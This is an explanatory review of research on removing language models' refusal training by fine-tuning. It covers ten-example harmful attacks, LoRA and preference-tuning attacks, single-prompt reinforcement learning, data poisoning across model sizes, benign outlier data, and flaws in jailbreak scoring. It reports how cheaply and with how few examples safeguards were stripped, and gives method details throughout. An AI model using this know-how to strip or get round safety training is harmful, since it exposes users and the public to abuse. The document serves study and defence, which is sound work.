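# Removing safety training from language models by fine-tuning: how little data it takes, and why it is hard to prevent

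## How safety training, fine-tuning and refusal tests work

A large language model is a program that continues text one word or word fragment (a "token") at a time. Companies that turn such a model into a public assistant train it further to follow instructions and to decline requests for things like malware and bomb recipes. Researchers call this declining *refusal*, and they call a model trained this way an *aligned model*. The training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and later training can adjust them again. Later training on a small dataset is called *fine-tuning*. Businesses use it to adapt a model to their own work, but it can also remove refusal. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that ten examples were enough to remove most refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's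 main chat models.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, trains a model only to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. After this stage alone, a model is a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a pretrained Llama model from Meta that had to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with executive orders, plant-breeding treaties and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that had gone through the later stages, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped.

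OpenAI set out the standard recipe for those later stages in its work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Predicting web pages is a different objective from following instructions "helpfully and safely", Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and they closed the gap in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
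2. Contractors ranked alternative answers from the model, on about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer people would prefer.
3. The main model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the weights towards answers that scored well.

Steps 2 and 3 together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning trains the model token by token on one given answer, whereas RLHF trains it on whole responses and also teaches it what to avoid. Current recipes add more stages, but developers still usually use supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to shape behaviour such as refusal. They include harmful requests in the training data and either pair them with safe answers or reward the model for declining.

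"Aligned" therefore has a limited meaning in this literature. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, and they do not claim that it captures human values in general.

Refusal training also seems to leave much of a model's harmful ability in place. Qi's fine-tuned models answered kinds of harmful request that had not appeared in the ten examples. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the same experiments, infers that fine-tuning mostly removes a guardrail and exposes behaviour the model already had. That is reasonable, since ten examples can hardly teach a model to write malware, but it is an inference from outputs, and testing it properly requires measurements inside the model.

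### The fine-tuning objective

Qi and colleagues write the objective of supervised fine-tuning like this:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\left(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\ \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Here *m* is the number of training examples. Example *i* has a system prompt *s*ᵢ (standing instructions that come before the conversation), a user message *u*ᵢ and a target response *a*ᵢ. The aligned model's weights before fine-tuning are θ, and Δθ is the change that fine-tuning makes to them. *p*(…) is the probability that the model with weights θ + Δθ produces exactly *a*ᵢ when given *s*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ.

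The negative logarithm turns this probability into a penalty. A response that the model was certain to give has a penalty of zero, while one with a chance of one in a thousand has a penalty of about 6.9. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty is a sum with one term per token. Training adjusts Δθ to minimize the total penalty.

The first step of safety training minimises the same kind of sum. The model learns to refuse if the target responses are polite refusals, and to comply if they are compliant answers to harmful requests. Researchers call training on such compliant answers *harmful fine-tuning*, and training on ordinary, harmless data *benign fine-tuning*. The sum has no term that rewards the model for keeping old behaviour, such as refusing requests outside the dataset.

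Training approaches the minimum in small moves. The software takes a batch of examples, computes the direction in which the penalty falls fastest, and shifts the weights that way. One such shift is a *gradient step*, and the *learning rate* sets how far the weights move in it. The *batch size* is the number of examples that the model processes before each update, and an *epoch* is one complete pass through the dataset, in the definitions of OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*. The number of steps follows:

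**gradient steps = epochs × examples ÷ batch size**

If the last batch of an epoch is incomplete, it usually still counts as a step. Qi's smallest run on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, used ten examples, a batch size of ten and five epochs, which makes five steps. A sample job in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide uses ten epochs and a batch size of one, which would give a hundred steps with the same ten examples.

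In *full fine-tuning*, every weight can change. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, minimises the same sum but restricts the form of Δθ. It freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many, so training needs less memory.

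LoRA needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning and works almost as well for an attacker. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models with both methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness afterwards was 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA.

### Who controls what

Studies of harmful fine-tuning assume one of two settings, and results from one do not automatically carry over to the other.

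| | Open weights | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The user chooses it freely | The user uploads it; the provider can inspect it, filter it or add to it |
| Training settings | The user chooses all of them | The provider runs the training and may let the user set a few |
| Finished model | The user has the weights | The provider keeps the weights; the user sends requests to the model |

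A developer loses all control over a model's weights once it releases them openly. No one can enforce a rule on a copy on someone else's computer, so, as Hossain and colleagues argue, only protection built into the weights before release can still help.

A hosting provider has more chances to intervene. It can screen the upload, mix refusal examples into the training data or test the finished model before making it available. It also bears more responsibility, because the harmful output comes from its own servers. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) note that users may upload harmful examples by accident, which they consider more common than deliberate uploads.

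The fine-tuning settings available to users have varied even within one service. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, they could set only the number of epochs. According to OpenAI's later documentation, users can also set the batch size and a learning-rate multiplier. Each job must include at least ten examples, which is also the size of Qi and colleagues' smallest harmful dataset.

OpenAI is closing this service. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Much of the published evidence on hosted fine-tuning comes from this platform, so it describes a kind of access that is ending at OpenAI, though not necessarily at other providers.

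Assumptions about the attacker also differ within each setting. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) assumes that the user of a hosted service can upload an entirely harmful dataset. In *Surgery* (2026), only a proportion *p* of the upload is harmful, and the provider cannot separate that part from the rest. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies a hybrid setting in which the developer releases most of the weights but locks a small part that matters for safety. The attacker has about a hundred harmful examples and a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and is not allowed to remove or replace the locked part. Success under that restriction is little evidence that a defence would work on an ordinary open-weight download, where nothing is locked.

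### Measuring the loss of refusal

A refusal test starts with a list of requests that an aligned model should decline. Qi and colleagues assembled 330 such requests, thirty for each of eleven categories from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. They kept the requests separate from the training examples because otherwise the test might only have measured memorisation.

Reading every answer by hand is slow, so researchers usually use another language model as the judge. In Qi's study, GPT-4 used the usage policy, the request and a scoring guide to score each answer for harm from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The *harmfulness rate* is the share of requests whose answers scored 5.

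Another common measure comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse.) They offer 313 test requests and a formula:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

The judge first decides whether the model refused (1) or not (0). It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the software rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores the average of the two rescaled ratings. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 2 for convincingness, for example, scores (0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A StrongREJECT average can differ greatly from a harmfulness rate. A model that gave half-useful answers to everything might have a StrongREJECT average of 0.5 and a harmfulness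 rate of zero.

*Attack success rate*, the loosest of these terms, is the share of test requests on which an attack succeeded, and researchers define success separately for each study. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the rate depends on that definition. One common definition counts a request as a success if any of up to *K* answers passes. If each independent try has a chance *p* of passing, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At *p* = 1%, ninety tries raise that chance to about 60%, although the attack has not improved.

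The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a judge model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. They read one model's final answers and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

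Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers and found the same bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored answers an average of 0.48 higher than the human raters did, while the study's own judge scored them 0.01 higher. Both studies concern prompts, but fine-tuning studies use the same scoring methods, and a fine-tuning study that only counts missing refusal phrases deserves considerable suspicion. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even a sound scoring guide's accuracy with one judge model does not carry over to another, and repeated measurements of the same model can disagree.

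### Why utility belongs in the test

Careful studies also measure *utility*, meaning how well the model still does ordinary tasks, because a model that produces gibberish refuses nothing. When Hossain and colleagues chose training settings purely for the highest StrongREJECT score, the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning exam. The model scored as very harmful, but it had lost much of the ability that would make its help useful. The scoring guide is used to rate whether an answer is specific and convincing, not whether it is correct.

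Their main results therefore include only runs in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by no more than a tenth of its starting value. For Qwen3-8B, the minimum is roughly 53%. The choice of a tenth is a judgment call, and harmfulness rises further if the limit is a fifth.

Souly and colleagues found a similar trade-off for jailbreak prompts. The prompts that best overcame refusal also tended to make the model's answers worse. Fine-tuning can avoid this trade-off. The averages of 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA both come from runs that stayed within the limit.

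### Four meanings of "how little"

Claims that a little data removes refusal can refer to four different quantities.

The simplest measure of how little data an attack needs is the number of harmful examples, such as the ten Qi used. This number matters most to an attacker who has to write or collect the examples. A hosting provider that screens uploads may care more about the share of the dataset that is harmful. In a weakened version of their attack, Hossain and colleagues made only 2% of the data harmful and capped training at 64 steps.

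The number of gradient steps is only a rough measure of how much training the model received, because a few steps at a high learning rate can move the weights further than many steps at a low one.

Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $0.20 to fine-tune a model on ten examples, not counting the work of preparing them. They estimate that safety training takes thousands or millions of data points.

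One fine-tuning run can be higher than another on some of these quantities and lower on others. Suppose a user hides 100 harmful examples in a dataset of 5,000 and trains for one epoch with a batch size of ten. Compared with Qi's five-step run on Llama-2-7b-Chat, this run has ten times as many harmful examples and a hundred times as many steps, but the harmful share of its data is only one-fiftieth as large.

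## Experiments that train on a few harmful examples

The most direct way to find out how little data removes refusal is to train an aligned model on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers, then test it on other requests. Qi and colleagues did this in October 2023. Most later experiments reuse their design with one change, such as a different model or training method.

### The ten-example experiment

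Qi and colleagues took their training examples from a public dataset of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers from a language model at Anthropic, an AI company. They cut each conversation down to one request and one harmful answer, checked by hand that every example really was harmful, and drew sets of 10, 50 and 100. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on each set for five epochs. Then they put their 330 test requests to the models. The harmfulness rates were:

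| Model | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

After training on ten harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from about 6 fully harmful answers out of 330 to about 293. With fifty examples it gave about six fewer than with ten, so the extra data made no visible difference. Llama-2-7b-Chat needed a little more data. Half of its answers were fully harmful after ten examples and four fifths after fifty, with no further increase at one hundred. Each model had the same system prompt before and after training, so a change of prompt cannot explain the rise.

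The ten-example run on Llama took five gradient steps, because the whole dataset fit in one batch and each of the five epochs made one update. The fifty-example run took 25 steps and the hundred-example run 50. The columns of the table therefore differ in the amount of training as well as data. Llama's rise from 50.0% to 80.3% could come from the forty extra examples or the twenty extra steps, and this design cannot separate the two effects. The number of steps for GPT-3.5 Turbo is unknown because OpenAI set the batch size.

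The test requests were new to the models, but Qi and colleagues built part of the test set from the same Anthropic dataset that supplied the training examples. Similar phrasing may have made the test somewhat easier for the attack. The test's eleven categories also vary widely in severity, yet tailored financial advice counts as much in the average as malware does.

Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Its removal in five training steps is some evidence for this, but weaker than it looks, because a few updates could also disable something deep in the network if they all pushed in the right direction.

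### Larger models, and more of them

Three other groups reported similar results in October and November 2023. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, trained eight open models from five organisations on 100 examples each. The models broke the safety rules on 0% to 25.5% of the test questions before this training and on 98.0% to 99.5% afterwards. The 200 test questions came from three categories that the researchers had kept out of the training data (illegal activity, hate speech and malware), which makes this a stricter test of generalisation than Qi's. The researchers also read the answers that passed an automatic filter, because some models began with a refusal and then helped anyway.

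Yang and colleagues varied the number of training examples for one of the eight models, Llama-2-13B-Chat. Its violation rate was 93.0% after training on 50 examples, 99.5% after 100, and 100% after 500 or 2,000. The batch size of 128 was larger than the 100-example dataset, so each epoch was again one training step, and this model needed only 15 steps. Its average score on six tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 55.8 to 55.1.

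In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) fine-tuned the largest Llama 2-Chat model using LoRA on a single graphics processor. This cut its refusals from 744 of 783 harmful requests to 5. Its general performance stayed level, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, going from 62% to 63%. The attack took little money, but the paper doesn't show how many examples it used, because the researchers withheld their training data and exact method to make copying harder.

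*Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning could also undo the safety training of GPT-4, the strongest model available at the time. The researchers trained it through OpenAI's service on 340 examples whose answers came from a weaker open model. Out of 59 test requests, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 before training and 56 afterwards. Training on the weaker model's answers lowered its MMLU accuracy only slightly, from 82.0% to 81.3%. When the researchers used about 30 examples, a tenth of the data, the share of harmful answers stayed close to 100%, but more of those answers included language discouraging the user.

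All of these models are now several generations old, and the figures below are history:

| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B-Chat | 100 | Within 1 GPU hour | Rule-breaking answers: 0% to 99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Not published | Under $200 | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | Under $245 | Harmful answers: 6.8% to 94.9% |

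The results in the last column can't be ranked, because each group counted something different. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals, so any answer that wasn't a refusal would have improved their result, even a useless one. Zhan and colleagues counted partially harmful answers as successes, whereas Qi's harmfulness rate includes only answers with the top score for harm. The costs also cover different things. Most of Zhan's $245 went on writing requests that GPT-4 would refuse. Zhan and colleagues put the training itself at about $63, whereas Qi's ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20.

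The computing time required then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one GPU, for less than $2.50. According to the paper, the same job took hundreds of GPU hours in 2022 and tens of hours in 2023.

The basic finding has held up on later models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained six open models from 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, which most of the 2023 experiments did not do. Before training, the models refused more than 90% of a standard set of harmful requests. After training on a hundred examples, none refused more than 6%. Below a hundred, the number of examples needed differed from model to model. Ten examples is now a common stress test for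 new defences, and *RefusalGuard* (2026) is a recent paper that uses it.

### One prompt and many answers

The smallest training set reported so far is a single prompt with no answer attached. In February 2026, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that training on one such prompt was enough to remove the safety behaviour of open models. They tested 15 models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. On Sorry-Bench, a test that covers 44 categories of harmful request, the attack success rate against OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B rose from 13% to 93%.

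One prompt can produce much more training text than one example in Qi's sense. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset supplies the answers, so a model given ten examples trains only on those ten. Russinovich and colleagues used reinforcement learning, as in the last step of RLHF. The model writes many answers to the same prompt, and a second model judges them. Each round produces new answers and judgements, so the model trains on a large amount of its own text.

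The count of one prompt therefore measures how much the attacker has to write. It is a poor measure of how much training took place, and it leaves out the judge, whose assessments carry a lot of information about what the attacker wants. An attacker who already has ten harmful examples gains little from needing only one prompt. But defenders can't stop this attack by keeping harmful datasets out of circulation, because it doesn't need one.

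When Qi and colleagues trained a model on harmful answers, some of the harmfulness might in principle have come from those answers. The reinforcement learning experiment gave the model no answers to imitate. This kind of training can only strengthen responses that the model already produces at least occasionally, so most of the ability behind the harmful answers must have been in the model from the start.

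The choice of test strongly affects how complete the removal looks. The same GPT-OSS-20B that scored 93% on Sorry-Bench reached only 46% on StrongREJECT, up from about zero. Training on a larger set of prompts raised the StrongREJECT score to 61%, while the Sorry-Bench score changed little, at 91%. StrongREJECT scores are probably lower because the test requires specific and convincing answers. The model also lost some ordinary ability, as its score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 69% to 59%.

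Averaged over all 15 models, training on one prompt worked nearly as well as training on a larger set. Russinovich and colleagues scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of utility the model kept. The single prompt scored 79% and the larger set scored 81%.

### Model size and the share of harmful data

A larger model might resist fine-tuning attacks better, because its developer can afford more safety training, or worse, because it learns faster. Most of the experiments above cannot show whether size helps, because their attacks succeed almost completely at every size. Lermen and colleagues, for example, largely eliminated refusals from the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2-Chat. A weaker attack would be needed to reveal any difference between sizes.

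Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a weaker attack of this kind on 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, nearly all of them harmless passages from books. The harmful share was 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%, which makes 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 harmful examples. After each of five epochs they measured how far the model's StrongREJECT score had risen above its own starting value, and they fitted a regression that can be written as:

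$$\text{rise in score} = \alpha_s + \gamma_p + \beta \log N$$

*N* is the number of parameters. The term α*ₛ* gives each model series its own baseline, so the regression compares large and small models in the same series. Similarly, γ*ₚ* gives each harmful share its own baseline. The slope β measures the effect of model size, and a positive β means that larger models pick up harmful behaviour faster.

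The coefficient on the logarithm of model size was positive, at 0.037 after one epoch and 0.063 after five, with a standard error of 0.020 for the second figure. If the logarithm is natural, as it usually is in such regressions, a model ten times larger gains about 0.15 more on the scale from 0 to 1 after five epochs. This is a disadvantage for large models, but it is modest compared with the effect of fine-tuning itself in the experiments above.

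Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger models may learn more from each example, or their safety training may be easier to remove. A second experiment in the same study gives some support to the first explanation. They trained the same models on a small share of politically slanted articles, and larger models picked up the slant faster too, with a slope of 0.040 after five epochs, even though there were no refusals to overcome. Faster learning in general would explain both results, but the safety training of larger models may also be easier to remove.

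Google's Gemma 2 was the one series in which larger versions seemed to be less susceptible than smaller ones. After correcting for having singled out this series because it was the most unusual, Bowen and colleagues put the probability that the trend was truly reversed at 96%. The pattern may be due more to the smallest model than to the largest, because the 2B version was more vulnerable than other models of its size. They also suggest that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, might be responsible.

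Bowen and colleagues found that higher shares of harmful examples generally produced more harmful behaviour. But every dataset had 5,000 examples, so the number of harmful examples rose with the share. These runs therefore can't be used to tell whether a hundred harmful examples would do much more damage among 500 harmless ones than among 50,000, or about the same. The researchers also didn't test shares below 0.5%. In an analysis they call exploratory, they found no sign that the effect of model size depended on the share.

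There is little evidence on models above 72 billion parameters. TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, adds runs with 64 examples on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, but these sizes are still within the range that Bowen and colleagues covered. Extending the slope from Bowen and colleagues to models many times larger would be a guess.

### How training methods compare

Besides supervised fine-tuning, developers also use *preference tuning*, in which each training example has two answers to the same request and training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The same algorithm can teach a model to refuse or to comply, depending on which answer is marked as preferred.

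Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six fine-tuning methods on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four methods were supervised (LoRA and its relatives QLoRA, AdaLoRA and IA3), and two used preference tuning (DPO and ORPO). The full training set had 390 harmful questions in 13 categories. The researchers then asked each model 1,900 other questions, and three judge models scored the answers by majority vote. On a sample of the answers, the vote agreed with human annotators at a level of 0.84.

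ORPO was the strongest method overall, but LoRA needed the least data. With one example per category, 13 in total, LoRA sharply increased the share of unsafe answers from three of the four models, and using more than five per category made little further difference. IA3 had almost no effect at any dataset size. The results for DPO are harder to interpret, because the study groups it with LoRA in its main comparison but finds it largely ineffective in the experiments that vary dataset size.

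LoRA needed fewer examples than ORPO but made the models less useful. Average utility across the four models fell from 74.7 to 68.5 after LoRA and to 73.6 after ORPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of LoRA's loss to worse instruction following. An attacker with few examples would therefore choose LoRA, while one who wants the most capable harmful model would choose ORPO.

The fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, resisted every method except ORPO. This fits the unusual trend that Bowen and colleagues found in the same series. It also shows that a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, since anyone who had tried only the four supervised methods would have called the model robust. Gemma-2-9B was also among the 15 models that Russinovich and colleagues attacked with reinforcement learning.

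Mistral-7B, another of the four models, scored high after training, but that is weak evidence of the training's effect because the model rarely refused harmful requests to begin with. Lee and colleagues dropped the same version from their experiments because it refused only 16% to 18% of a standard set of harmful requests before any attack.

It is less clear whether LoRA is more dangerous than full fine-tuning. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), a study of models that take both images and text, reports that LoRA left them less safe than full fine-tuning did on the same data. After the researchers removed the harmful examples, the two methods gave similar results. They suggest that LoRA learns more from a small amount of data, so a few harmful examples would have a larger effect. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between the methods on text models, so the gap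 may depend on the dataset and the training settings.

### Why a few examples affect so many requests

Training on ten or a hundred harmful examples changes how a model responds to requests very different from those examples. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B-Chat only on English, and its violation rate rose from 19.0% to 92.5% in French and from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese. They trained on single exchanges, but the unsafe behaviour continued into a second turn in 28 of 30 trial conversations. Variety in the training data mattered little. When they raised the number of categories from two to ten but kept the number of examples at 100, an automatic measure of harmfulness rose only from 0.0138 to 0.0153.

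The usual explanation is that refusal is largely a single behaviour shared across topics. The examples in a harmful dataset cover different subjects, but the assistant complies in all of them. Gradient updates reinforce what the examples have in common, so training mostly changes the model's willingness to answer. The model draws the knowledge for its answers from pretraining, which covered far more than any fine-tuning dataset. Qi and colleagues make a related point, connecting their result to pretrained models' general ability to learn a task from a few demonstrations.

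An experiment with image generators partly tests this explanation. If training only removes the unwillingness, its effect should spread less in a model that lacks some of the relevant abilities. Russinovich and colleagues trained a safety-tuned image generator on 200 sexual prompts, and the share of harmful images for such prompts rose from 56% to nearly 90%. The increase was smaller and less consistent for violent and disturbing prompts. They suggest that text models already have most of the relevant abilities, while image models cannot depict some things. But they proposed this after seeing the result, and image generators differ from language models in many other ways.

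Refusal can be restored just as quickly. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report that training on a single safety example fully restored refusal in models that had lost it, however many harmful examples the attack had used. This suggests that the harmful training had not erased what the models knew about which requests to refuse, since one example could hardly bring all of that knowledge back.

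Two results suggest that fine-tuning raises the threshold for refusing, leaving the most unfamiliar or most serious requests above it, rather than simply switching refusal off. Lermen and colleagues tested their 70B model on 103 requests involving copyright, a topic missing from the training data. Their totals imply that it refused about a dozen of these, compared with 5 of the 783 requests on topics the data covered. Zhan and colleagues wrote 16 harder requests for their fine-tuned GPT-4, which refused 6 of them at first and complied only after several turns of conversation. Outputs alone cannot establish whether fine-tuning raises the threshold or switches refusal off, so researchers have turned to measurements inside the model.

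### What these experiments cannot show

An experiment that succeeds with ten examples shows that ten can be enough for that model under those settings, but not that ten is the minimum. Qi and colleagues tried no fewer than ten, and Yang and colleagues no fewer than 50. The result may also depend on which examples are chosen, and most of the early studies report one figure per setting without indicating how much it would vary with different examples.

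Counting refusals can overstate harm in fine-tuned models, as it does with jailbreak prompts. Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests both by looking for an explicit refusal and by using a classifier that rates content as safe or unsafe. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, more than a tenth. In 92% of those cases, the answer contained no recognisable refusal but the classifier rated it safe.

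Even a good harm score doesn't measure what matters most to policymakers, whether the answers would help someone do damage. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their scores reflect inappropriate content but not how realistic or serious the harm would be. A search engine could supply the expertise needed for most of the test requests. Whether a model answers them is therefore weak evidence of how much it could add to a skilled attacker's abilities, which depends as much on the model's capabilities as on its refusals.

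Most of these experiments also lack a matched control, in which the same model is fine-tuned for the same number of steps on the same number of harmless examples. Some of the drop in refusals could therefore come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the harmful examples. The datasets with no harmful content in the study by Bowen and colleagues come closest to such a control.

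## Experiments that train on harmless data

Most people who fine-tune a model want it to write in their company's style or get better at one kind of task. They aren't trying to remove its safety training, and their data contains nothing harmful. In the paper that introduced the ten-example attack, Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusal, though far less than fine-tuning on harmful data does.

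### Ordinary instruction data

The two main datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on each for one epoch. They also attached an image encoder to the Llama model and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about pictures. The harmfulness rates on their 330 test requests were:

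| Model | Dataset | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about 105 fully harmful answers, up from 18. Training on ten harmful examples instead raised the number to about 293. Llama's harmfulness rate rose by 16 points after one epoch on Alpaca, which takes around 400 gradient steps (about 52,000 examples at the batch size of 128 that Qi and colleagues used for Llama). Ten harmful examples raised it by 50 points in five steps.

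The damage to safety varied by category. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were among the weaker categories in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these topics less well, or that the pretraining data was unbalanced.

Later models show the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports StrongREJECT scores between 0.20 and 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models after one epoch on Dolly.

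In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) compared harmful and harmless training data under the same settings, a control that most experiments with harmful data lack. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on different sets of 100 examples, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested the resulting models on 520 harmful requests. After training on Qi's harmful examples, 65.8% of the answers received the top score for harm, compared with 13.0% after random examples from Alpaca and 8.2% after random examples from Dolly. Fine-tuning in itself therefore accounted for at most about a fifth of the effect on this model.

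### A hundred chosen examples

Some harmless examples weaken safety training far more than others. Luxi He and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by how closely they resembled a few known harmful ones, in the model's internal activity or in the weight changes they would cause. Training on the top 100 from Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 71.0%, slightly higher than the rate from training on openly harmful data. The top 100 from Dolly gave 53.3%, and the bottom 100 from one ranking of Alpaca gave only 3.8%.

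They chose these examples using Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the same Alpaca set also weakened the safety training of other models. The success rate on Llama-3-8B was 57.0% with the chosen examples and 25.9% with random ones. On Gemma-7B, the rates were 49.3% and 34.2%.

Many of the top-ranked examples were lists or maths problems. To test whether the format was responsible, the researchers rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists. The success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is good evidence that the format caused the increase, since the questions stayed the same and the answers changed mainly in form.

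But lists don't always weaken safety. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, fine-tuned three models on full datasets of more than ten thousand examples each and found that clearly itemised answers usually protected safety. Training on a science and technology dataset raised Mistral's share of unsafe answers from 16.0% to 46.7%. When Mistral was instead trained on a version whose answers another model had rewritten in a structured format, the share was 12.2%. The two studies differ in dataset size, models and training method, so it is unclear which difference reversed the effect. Given the conflicting results, telling users to avoid lists would be poor advice.

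Li and colleagues also noticed that thousands of answers in one harmless dataset, on Singaporean culture, contained phrases in which the assistant described itself as an AI. After training on a reformatted version of the dataset, Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of harmful questions when those phrases were included and 39.3% when they were removed. For Qwen2, removing them raised the share only from 4.3% to 5.8%.

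Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, selected examples without comparing them to harmful ones. They looked for outliers, harmless examples that would have an unusually strong effect on the model during training. Their measure was the average harm score from 1 to 5 on Qi's 330 requests:

| Training data for Llama-2-7B-Chat | Average harm score |
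|---|---|
| None | 1.18 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.13 |
| 100 outliers from Alpaca | 3.47 |
| 100 outliers from Dolly | 3.71 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.55 |

Fine-tuning on the random examples did not measurably reduce the model's safety, even though it lowered the model's score on a test of ordinary conversation from 5.40 to 3.61 out of 10. So a model can get considerably worse in general without starting to give harmful answers.

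The first version of this selection method mostly picked examples with very short answers. A model trained on these examples also answered harmful requests in a word or two, answers too short to be of much practical use. Guan and colleagues then corrected the method for answer length, and the resulting models gave fuller answers.

The researchers found that harm peaked with about 50 to 100 selected Dolly examples and gradually fell as they added more. They suggest that larger selections weaken the effect because they contain more material unrelated to harmfulness. This is plausible, because each larger set included examples from further down the same ranking. The result doesn't show that adding harmless data makes fine-tuning safer in general. In a separate test, a mixture of about 2,000 Dolly examples, only 1% of them outliers, still produced a clearly more harmful model than random data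 did.

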